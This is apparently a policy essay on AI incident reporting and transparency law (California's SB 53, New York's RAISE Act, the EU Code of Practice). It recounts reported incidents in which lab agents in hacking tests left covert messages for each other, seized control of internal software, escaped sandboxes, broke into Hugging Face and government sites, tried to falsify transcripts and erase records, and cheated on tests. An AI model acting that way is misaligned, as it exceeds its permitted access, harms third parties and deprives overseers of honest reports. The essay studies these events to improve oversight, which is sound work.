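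The hypothetical training method that makes a model hide its mistakes closely resembles United's near miss, because one company knows about a danger that a rival may run into. An anonymous notice to every lab, describing the behaviour and how to test for it, would be very useful even if it left out the method. LawAI wants California's Office of Emergency Services to have the power to send confidential alerts of this kind. Even if SB 53 required the lab to report the finding, the lab's short statement would not need to name the training method.

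Other parts of aviation and medicine offer better models for the AI industry, where companies hold the records. Many airlines routinely analyse flight recorder data to find risky patterns, such as overly fast landing approaches, even when the crew reported nothing. A non-profit, MITRE, combines data from dozens of airlines so that the FAA and the industry can see trends without learning which crew was responsible. Labs already log what their agents do, and could give a similar body regular counts of sandbox escapes and attempts to avoid monitoring. The counts would be comparable only if the labs used the same definitions and searched equally hard.

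Labs could still opt out of voluntary sharing. Like AI labs, makers of medical devices hold much of the information about their products' failures, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires them to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers' mandatory reports make up 90% of the reports in the agency's central database. Manufacturers must report even a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. A similar rule for AI would cover some of the near misses that SB 53 leaves out, but labs and regulators would first have to agree on how to judge what a model might do next time.

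## Incidents that came to light from outside

Reporting rules depend on a lab noticing an incident and deciding that it qualifies. The public learned of the Hugging Face incident because the victim noticed it first. Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets, published what it knew before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible.

### Who knew what, and when

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first warning inside the company came in late May 2026, when an internal team saw examples of two behaviors. Agents in training runs had begun leaving messages for one another in software that supplied them with code packages, and some had reached the internet without permission.

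On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and saw that the agents were using the package software to exchange messages. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that the staff on call advised there was no need to stop the test. The agents then overloaded the software until it failed. On 5 July responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They told the software's maker about the flaw the next day, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

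Two groups of OpenAI staff had seen signs of the message board by the end of June, but the leaders handling the July outage still did not know about it. An outsider who questioned those leaders that week could have received an honest but wrong answer.

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week, with the help of AI that sorts its security alerts, and contained it. On 16 July, the company published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which correctly attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents and said the company had reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents ran on. It thought someone might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an unrestricted open-weight model, and did not mention the possibility of a lab's own test.

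OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking whether the breach affected its data. Two days later, an alert pointed to suspicious activity on OpenAI's internal systems, which staff did not at first connect with the breach. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI identified itself publicly on 21 July.

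### How OpenAI's account changed

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, OpenAI added that the second model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. Readers of the first statement could easily have taken "pre-release" to mean a future product.

The July statement also said, immediately after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. The August timeline shows that the team noticed activity on OpenAI's own network six days after the break-in ended. The July wording was defensible, but it gave OpenAI more credit than the full timeline does.

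More details emerged under pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July AI executives were demanding a fuller account, and that OpenAI promised a technical report that day without saying when it would be published. Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem a few days later, with contributions from OpenAI. On 5 August OpenAI described the message board at a security conference. On 26 August, five weeks after first admitting involvement, OpenAI published a 37-page report that set out the warnings from May, June and early July. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of these warnings could have led to an earlier response.

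Almost everything the public knows about those warnings comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Mission Local that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

### Why the law did not require a report

On 10 August two committees of the California Assembly held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services, said that the recent incidents had become public through voluntary disclosure. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the office had received any reports through its SB 53 portal. Snow said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but that OpenAI's incident "did not meet the threshold".

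Snow did not explain this in detail, but most of the reasoning is easy to infer. Nobody had reported a death or injury, and there was no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. The remaining category, for models that deceive their developer, requires no harm, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

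The exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deception itself. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, but METR's team found that the agents had also tried to falsify their own transcripts, which nobody had asked them to do. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion did not apply. The state would still have to show that the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk, which would be harder.

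The office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible for ordinary data breaches, but in this incident a lab lost control of its own models. Senator Scott Wiener said that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Mission Local also reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation.

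A compulsory report might have told the public very little, because SB 53 requires only a short statement and keeps it confidential. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Bauer-Kahan criticised the law's "gaping holes" but thought the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under it. But a company can decide how much to include in a voluntary account and when to publish it.

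In late August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Fortune reported that OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

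The attack on Hugging Face would clearly meet this definition. Because the definition includes the word "could", it might also cover some of the agents that reached the internet in May. But it would probably exclude the takeover of OpenAI's own software in early July, which was the clearest warning before the break-in. The proposal would have been a relatively small burden on OpenAI, since it announced more monitoring of its own that same week, while its competitors would have had to do the same.

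### Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic searched its own logs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that these cases had a different cause. An outside company that ran a hacking test for Anthropic had left an internet connection open, and Claude had not escaped from a sandbox. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet connection. The organisations had names very similar to those of the targets in the test. Anthropic notified them after it found the cases.

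Guru said one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 would therefore probably not have required a report on that model, however much harm it had caused.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers had disclosed similar incidents, in which models taking hacking tests left the test environment to cheat. The British researchers, from AISI, had been testing one of Anthropic's Mythos models. Risky Bulletin reported that AISI became suspicious when it noticed unusual traffic leaving its test environment. AISI could investigate without waiting for Anthropic because it was running the test.

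In July, KQED had warned that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and others did not mean they had avoided such incidents. Meta's disclosure less than three weeks later showed the warning was reasonable.

### Traces on public websites

The attack on Hugging Face also prompted outsiders to look for other agents. Two researchers searched the internet in the following weeks, according to Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed*, and in late August they found a small German wiki that agents had used as a message board. Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues reported about 18,000 posts in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki on 4 September. The agents had been looking up facts online for a timed task and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. They described themselves as OpenAI agents, but the researchers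 thought they were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents on the wiki were its own.

The researchers believed OpenAI had already discovered the wiki. Reuters reported that some people at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted widening its investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Willison, who quoted both accounts, could not see why a company would cover up something when dozens of public websites held the evidence. His argument against a deliberate cover-up is fair, but a company could still gain time by staying silent. Most of the wiki activity had ended in June, about two months before the researchers found it.

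Investigators used clues from the wiki to search other sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the published data to an AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases the agents had used. He was sharing further sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). His volunteer group later found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a chemistry wiki for high-school students. Reuters' Satter and Seetharaman could not verify every claim, and the investigators they interviewed gave different totals, all above ten.

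Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, examined public records from urlquery.net, a service that visits web addresses and checks them for security threats. AI agents that could not open a page themselves had used the service to fetch it, which left a record. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attempted hacks, against the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents turned to hacking when ordinary ways of finding information failed, not as part of a hacking test. The records dated back to at least 6 March, with weaker signs of similar activity in November 2025.

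Transluce's records showed no successful break-in. But on the day it published them, Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to non-public government information (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*). According to a Ukrainian article, the agents had tried to hack four government websites and had got into one (Сизов, 2026, *Протягом місяців агенти OpenAI атакували онлайн-бази даних, щоб знайти маловідомі факти*). Transluce thought the Australian case probably overlapped with its own findings. It had cautioned that agents might have succeeded through private scans or other services, which its data did not include. Public traces can show some of what agents tried, but outsiders may need the victim's records to learn how far the agents got.

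A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described failed attempts against the US Department of Education and Canada's national archive. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, counted 55 websites that OpenAI's agents had targeted between March and September. Asymmetric Security found that most of the data the agents collected was public, according to *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026). It also found evidence that the agents had used unusual methods to erase records, so some of their activity may be impossible to trace.

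### How sure an attribution can be

Showing that two traces came from the same group of agents is easier than showing who was running them. If the same obscure questions appear on several unrelated websites within a few days, coincidence is unlikely. Transluce linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the agents on the German wiki because the targets, methods and timing matched. It could not link the attempt on the New Mexico library as directly, and it was less confident about the November activity, which was less sophisticated.

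The evidence connecting the wiki to OpenAI was weaker at first. The agents said they came from OpenAI, but a model can be wrong about itself, and a person could imitate one. Some network addresses led to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. These clues made OpenAI the most likely source, and OpenAI later confirmed that it was. The confirmation also strengthened Transluce's attributions, because investigators could compare new traces with a group whose operator they knew.

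Outsiders who identify the model in an incident may still not know who was running it. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists several cases in which both are unknown. In another case, it names MiniMax, GLM and Grok models that tried to get around website restrictions while taking public benchmarks. Anyone can download and run GLM 5.2, so its developer may have had nothing to do with the test. Someone who recognised GPT-5.6 Sol in Hugging Face's logs could not have known from that alone whether OpenAI or a customer was running it.

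Cryptographic signatures would be much stronger evidence. Willison found that ChatGPT's agent signed its requests, so websites can check them against a key that OpenAI publishes. If labs signed all traffic from their internal tests, a victim could identify the source quickly. But the signature might be lost if an agent fetched a page through another service, as many did with urlquery.net. An agent trying to avoid detection might also find a way to send unsigned requests.

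### Would the later disclosures have come anyway?

OpenAI would probably have discovered the attack even if Hugging Face had said nothing in public. The alert on 19 July came from OpenAI's own network, and the stolen credentials led its staff to Hugging Face.

It is less clear that OpenAI would have told the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), on 20 July it had voluntarily described another incident, in which it paused a pre-release model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub. This suggests it was willing to disclose at least some failures. But it had not announced the takeover of its own software on 5 July, and it reportedly knew about the German wiki for weeks without saying so. By the time OpenAI recognised its role in the Hugging Face attack, the victim had already published an account and was looking for the source,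 so silence would have been risky.

The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, because Guru said directly that OpenAI's incident had led the company to review its logs. Anthropic might still have found its cases eventually anyway. For Meta, the public evidence is little more than timing. Meta may have searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure, or it may already have known and decided that this was a good moment to speak.

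Earlier outside investigations also led to later ones. The researchers who found the wiki were looking for agents like those that had attacked Hugging Face. Transluce began its work after those researchers published, and Asymmetric Security began after reports about the Australian and American government websites. Without Hugging Face's disclosure, someone might still have noticed thousands of strange posts on a wiki, but they would have had less reason to suspect a frontier lab.

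### What outsiders could not have found

Outsiders can detect a model's behaviour only if it affects a system they can see. The first message board was on OpenAI's own server, so nobody outside the company could have found it. Even agents that reach other companies' systems can escape notice. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents created a repository on Hugging Face using access tokens that the site's users had accidentally exposed. OpenAI described this publicly in August and said it had no evidence of a link to the July attack.

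The incidents that outsiders find are a poor guide to how often models misbehave. A group of agents that leaves 18,000 messages on a public website is much easier to find than an agent that quietly reads one file. Searches can't find anything about a model that misbehaves only on its developer's network.

Traces found outside a lab also reveal little about the research behind a model. The wiki showed what kind of task OpenAI had given its agents, which the public would not otherwise have known. Transluce thought the agents might have learned to get around restrictions over one or more training runs, but could not prove it. OpenAI, which had access to the training records, found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that training had reinforced the behaviour.

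Outsiders would see no trace of the hypothetical training method that makes a model hide its mistakes if the model worked only on the lab's own systems. Such cases may become harder to find as labs improve their security. By August, Anthropic had stopped running tests with open internet access, and OpenAI was restricting access during its own tests. These measures should protect other companies from further break-ins, but they will leave outside researchers with fewer traces.

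## Disclosure required by frontier AI laws

Disclosure laws require a lab to produce certain documents on a schedule or whenever it releases a model, so this information doesn't depend on traces, leaks or accidents. SB 53 is the only such American law in force for frontier labs. Under it, anyone can read a lab's promises and its reports on released models, but reports on internal deployment go only to the state.

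### What a lab must publish

Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. AGORA's copy of the statute lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds a lab uses to decide that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the protections it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased weights. Two of the ten concern internal deployment. A lab must explain how it reviews its risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

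A lab writes its own framework, including the thresholds, and must then follow it. The state doesn't judge whether the protections are good enough. The lab must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Readers of a framework learn what the lab has promised to do, but not the results of doing it.

Labs report results in a second document, the transparency report, which is due by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Larger developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and other steps they took to follow their framework. A system card containing all the required information meets the requirement.

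Under the law, a lab deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. Mythos Preview therefore needed a report when Anthropic gave it to selected partners, even though the public could not use it. OpenAI's research prototype did not need one, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Sharing a model mainly so that someone else can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. This exception is sensible, because labs would otherwise have a reason to avoid outside testing.

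A lab can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the full version for five years. The government doesn't check the redactions before publication, but an investigator could later ask for the full version.

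The law also bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own framework. It isn't limited to documents the law requires, so it should also apply to blog posts and interviews. But if a lab says nothing about a risk, there is no statement to check.

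### What only the state sees

SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the Office in writing. They are the only routine reports under the law that cover unreleased models.

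The statute doesn't list what a summary must contain. The Office must restrict access to the summaries to officials with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. The Office's annual public-safety report will cover incidents but not internal use. Another clause lets officials pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it doesn't mention the summaries, so it is unclear whether even a state legislator could read one.

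A lab reporting every three months would have sent about three summaries by early December 2026. Outsiders can't tell how many summaries the Office received, how long they were, or whether any worried the officials who read them.

If a lab found that a new training method made an internal model hide its mistakes, the finding should affect the lab's assessment, because such a model is harder to oversee. The state might then hear of it within months. But the lab could accurately summarize the finding as "newly identified limits of monitoring", which wouldn't tell an official what the model did or which method caused it.

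### How internal-use assessments became confidential

An earlier version of SB 53, from July 2025, would have given the public much more information. It required large developers to publish on their websites every assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to that month's analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Each developer would have set its own schedule, in days, in its published safety protocol.

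Amendments of 5 September replaced publication of the assessments with confidential summaries. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among the changes that narrowed the bill in response to its opponents, but did not record who asked for it. The reason given in the final act is that the assessments might contain information that could threaten public safety.

This reason is weaker than it looks, because the July version already allowed labs to redact anything that endangered public safety or their own security. A better argument is that even a heavily redacted assessment could reveal to competitors that a lab had an unannounced model and roughly when it had started using it. The legislature could have dealt with that by delaying publication for a few months.

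The same amendments weakened the requirements for release reports. The July version of the bill would have required a lab to disclose how long outside assessors under contract had access to the model, whether they were independent, and any limits on what they could tell the public or the government. If a release posed a catastrophic risk, the lab would also have had to explain why it went ahead. The final law requires only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which a lab could describe in one sentence. The legislature also dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

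The committee acknowledged in its September analysis that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, and that release reports cover only released models. It presented the confidential summaries as the remedy. The summaries give a government this information, but the independent researchers who would be most likely to notice a weak argument cannot read them.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

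New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the final version of the act as close to SB 53, with a few important differences.

Unlike California, New York requires large developers to register. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that these companies must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. They were writing in January, before Governor Hochul signed the final text. New York also requires confidential quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and its regulator will know from the register which companies should be sending them.

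The other difference, in regulatory power, may matter more in the long run. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the New York department has broad powers to write and enforce rules. It may therefore be able to specify what a summary must contain. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power.

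Illinois also requires transparency and safety frameworks from large developers, along with the independent audits that California dropped. An auditor can compare a lab's framework with what its staff do, which the public can't do by reading the framework.

The EU's Code of Practice requires two main documents from companies that sign it. The Safety and Security Framework describes in general terms how a company manages serious risks, much like the Californian framework. The Model Report is far more detailed, and gives a particular model's capabilities and evaluation results. Charnock and colleagues point out that it must also explain how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. SB 53 doesn't require an equivalent disclosure about automated research.

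Model Reports go to the EU's AI Office. The public gets a shortened version only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. Separately, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, one of the few legal duties anywhere concerning training data.

The Model Report has the same weakness as California's release report, because a company must submit one only when it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that European officials would mainly see the general framework and any reports of serious incidents for a model that stays internal.

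The Act may still cover some models that a lab uses only internally. Under one of its recitals, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which can include the provider's own use. An internal coding agent with access to company tools would probably qualify. But nobody has tested this reading in court, and it applies only if the lab uses the system in the EU. A prototype that never leaves a Californian data centre would probably not be covered.

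### Three gaps in the rules on internal deployment

Kwon and Casper compared the Californian, New York and European rules with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found three gaps that all four shared to some degree.

The rules are unclear about which internal uses they cover. California and New York both require a lab to review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to how long staff use the model, how many staff use it, or how much the company relies on the results. A lab could therefore call a model experimental while hundreds of engineers used it every day. The federal bill has a larger gap. It would prohibit deployment by companies that don't comply, but it defines deployment as release outside the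 developer's custody, so the prohibition could never apply to a model used only inside the company.

Fixed reporting dates also work poorly for internal models, because labs can change these models continuously. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a lab assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be a very different system. If the lab judges each change minor, it doesn't have to report anything before the next quarterly summary. In the Hugging Face incident, about seven weeks passed between the first internal warning in late May and the end of the attack, so the whole episode could have fallen between two quarterly reports.

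The third gap is that regulators can't ask about systems they don't know exist. Under the federal bill, the Department of Energy could demand a company's code, training data and model weights. But a company could run a powerful model internally for years without the department having a reason to ask, because there would be no customer complaints or tests by outside researchers to alert officials.

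For the largest labs, this problem is a little less severe than it sounds. Every regulator can name the handful of them, so an official could ask each one for a list of its internal models. Checking the answers would be harder, because neither California's law nor New York's provides an independent way to verify what a lab writes about its internal systems. The federal bill would give officials material to check it against, and the new Illinois audits, which the paper predates, might do the same.

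Kwon and Casper suggest basing the rules on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. That targets the right models, but officials would depend on the company's description of the system's use. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. A law could combine the two, using the threshold to determine who must report and the questions about use to determine what they report.

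### What a useful report would contain

Officials can learn very little from a quarterly summary that meets every legal requirement. Charnock and colleagues try to fix this with a list of questions, in four categories, about internal models. They weigh what outsiders would gain from the answers against what labs would lose.

| Category | Examples | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; their share of internal computing | Early warning of sudden jumps and faster automation | Reveals research strategy; may push rivals to speed up |
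| Usage | What tasks the models do; how long they run without human steering | Shows how much harm an internal accident could do | Reveals working methods; may attract criticism |
| Safety mitigations | How the lab monitors models and has tried to defeat its own monitoring | Lets experts find weaknesses | Could help attackers, or the models themselves, evade safeguards |
| Governance | Which uses the lab prohibits; who has access | Shows who could misuse a model and how staff can raise concerns | Exposes weak procedures; may discourage labs from examining themselves |

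To limit these drawbacks, the paper generally recommends publishing summaries and keeping the details confidential, but some of its distinctions are more useful. A lab can safely describe how it trains a model to behave well, because this rarely helps an attacker break in, but the design of a particular monitoring system belongs in a confidential report. A lab could publish its use of computing power as a relative figure, but should keep even that confidential if it might alarm competitors into a race.

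For labs unwilling to answer everything, Charnock and colleagues choose four priorities:

- which worrying behaviours the lab monitors for, and how it plans to respond;
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
- which safety measures apply to internal models;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The last of the four questions is probably the best, because its answer is a number. A lab could answer the others with phrases such as "appropriate monitoring", but it would find it hard to disguise a fall from 80% to 30% in the share of changes that experts review.

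Charnock and colleagues prefer separate reports to an extra section in a system card, with a report due every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. A system card describes one released model, so it can easily miss internal work that did not contribute to a particular release. Their paper, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, also recommends a new report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model goes into internal use, and it sets out one format meant to satisfy the Californian, New York and EU rules. A single format would reduce paperwork for labs and let officials compare one lab's reports with another's.

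Both proposals are weak on verification. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a lab could understate its risks if nobody can check, but they think labs have only weak incentives to mislead, because others can hold them to their published frameworks. This is too optimistic about internal models, because a published promise helps outsiders only if they can see whether the lab kept it, and so far they have been able to do that mainly for released models.

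### The complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, both times by comparing the company's promises with its published documents.

The first complaint came in February 2026, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the company's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

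OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, though Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it was clear. The company also conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

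OpenAI may have been right about the risk, but it handled the wording of its framework poorly. SB 53 lets a lab change its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. OpenAI instead explained how it interpreted its own rule in the safety report it issued with the model, so the public learned of that interpretation only once the model was out.

The second complaint, in September, was simpler. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, the policy document that SB 53 requires. In it, the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini reported that OpenAI had then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any risk tiers for them. The Midas Project counted at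 least three violations.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, because it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework. It described that framework as the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. This is a reasonable defence for cyber risk, because readers still got a rating under another name, and Astra was rated "critical", the highest level. It doesn't work for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category, according to the Midas Project. That assessment was therefore missing just after the Hugging Face incident had demonstrated the danger.

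Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December, there was no public sign that it had acted on either complaint. It sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face incident, which became public independently of SB 53's disclosure rules.

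The fines are small. The maximum for a single violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with just enough revenue to count as large. If a court treated every missing tier as a separate violation, 12 of them would cost at most $12 million. Kwon and Casper suggest stronger penalties, including fines that grow with revenue and a ban on new releases until the company fixes its internal compliance. A ban would probably be the most effective, since a delayed release can cost a lab far more than $1 million.

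### California's plans for automated research and outside oversight

Under SB 53, labs write their own safety rules and California checks whether they follow them. Governor Newsom released recommendations on 18 November that would change this. According to the Governor's summary, the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing through training, development and deployment. The state could also order a shutdown in an emergency.

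Unlike release reports, independent testing during training would cover models that no one plans to release. It would also provide some of the verification that the confidential summaries lack. California already has part of the legal framework for this, because Newsom has signed the two bills on independent verifiers and a register of auditors.

The recommendations also call for transparency into automated AI research and for power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. To enforce a cap, the state would need to know how much of a lab's research was being done by AI, and METR's work at Anthropic showed that this is hard to measure even from inside the lab. If the definition of recursive self-improvement required the complete absence of human input, a lab could avoid the cap by having one engineer approve each step.

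None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation. Provisions may still be removed before a bill passes, as happened with SB 53, which included independent audits and public reports on internal use two months before it passed without them.

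### Making nearly all research public

A much more radical proposal, full research transparency, would make nearly all frontier AI research public almost immediately. Its supporters present it as part of a US-China agreement to slow AI development and verify that neither side is cheating.

Companies would do their research in data centres separate from those that serve customers. Code, experiments, training runs and the models' written reasoning would go into a database, and anyone could request material from it. Model weights, some of the training data and some technical settings would stay secret. To make the weights hard to steal, the data centres would send out only about one megabyte of data per second, and a public log would record all of it. Outsiders could also buy computing time in these data centres and run their own experiments on unfinished models.

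The speed limit would not stop theft by itself. At one megabyte per second, a thief using the whole connection could copy a one-terabyte model in about 12 days, so someone would have to spot the attempt in the log.

Supporters argue mainly that governments would make better decisions. The people who know most about a lab's newest models work for that lab, and officials who want to regulate it have to rely on them. If the evidence were public, academics and competitors could challenge a weak safety argument, and many more researchers could work on making the models safe.

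They also think open research would give labs less reason to race. Suppose a lab considers a design that makes models more capable but their reasoning unreadable. Today it may go ahead because it fears that a rival already has. With open research, it could see whether any rival had started, and it would gain little from going first because everyone could copy the result. In the hypothetical case, a competitor would learn that a training method made a model hide its mistakes and exactly what the method was. No existing law or voluntary arrangement would give it both pieces of information.

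A more moderate version of the full transparency plan would place auditors inside the research centres and publish only redacted reports. Supporters of full transparency estimate very roughly that two-thirds of new algorithms would leak to secret projects under their plan, compared with just under half under the moderate one. They accept the extra leakage because they consider bad regulation the greater danger. They admit they are not security experts, and the choice between the plans depends heavily on these estimates.

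### Theft, misuse and lost incentives

The best argument for keeping the summaries short is that disclosure can help thieves even if the weights stay secret. A company's best internal model may be more valuable than anything it sells, and Kwon and Casper expect foreign governments to target such models. Spies can learn from public reports which companies have these models and what monitoring to avoid. Confidential reporting reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because an office holding detailed reports from every frontier lab would itself be an attractive target.

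Misuse is the strongest objection to publishing research methods. Nobody can recall an algorithm after publication, and a group with enough chips could use it to train a dangerous model without a large lab's safeguards. Full research transparency depends on an international agreement to control large-scale computing, which would limit who could do this, but no such agreement exists. If a single country published its labs' methods now, it would help less careful developers everywhere and get nothing in return.

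Companies would also have less reason to pay for research if competitors got the results for free. Supporters of full transparency welcome this effect on research that makes models more powerful, because they want progress to slow. But safety research costs money too, and its results can embarrass the company that pays for it. The supporters concede that labs might avoid studies that could make them look bad. Charnock and colleagues see a similar danger in compulsory reports on governance. The researchers in the hypothetical case might never have tested whether their model hid its mistakes if they had known the answer would appear on a public website.

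### Reports written to say little

A lab can comply with the laws already in force and reveal almost nothing. SB 53 holds a large developer to whatever its framework promises, so a developer can avoid legal risk by making only vague promises. The Midas Project, a watchdog, could catch OpenAI omitting risk tiers only because OpenAI had promised them. If OpenAI had promised "appropriate assessments" instead, the watchdog would have had no specific commitment to check.

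The ban on misleading statements is a limited remedy. For example, a court would probably not find Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" materially misleading, even though the company's private estimate was just under two.

Kwon and Casper propose that regulators receive the underlying evaluation data and methods in confidence, with set criteria for an adequate assessment. This would make vague reports much harder to write while keeping trade secrets and security details from the public. It would also require officials who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one, and the labs pay such people far more than a state can. New York's new office may be able to impose such requirements through its own rules, without new legislation, once the RAISE Act takes effect in January.

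## Laws outside AI that bring out company research

California's AI law is less than a year old, so nobody knows how labs will behave under it in the long run. Other industries have withheld worrying research for much longer, and legislators and courts have found ways to make some of it public. Chemical companies must report dangerous findings, and drug companies must register trials before they know the results. A lawsuit can force almost any company to hand over internal documents, and securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to warn investors about serious risks. Labs already face lawsuits and securities law, but legislators would have to adapt the chemical and drug rules to AI.

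### Reporting dangerous findings about chemicals

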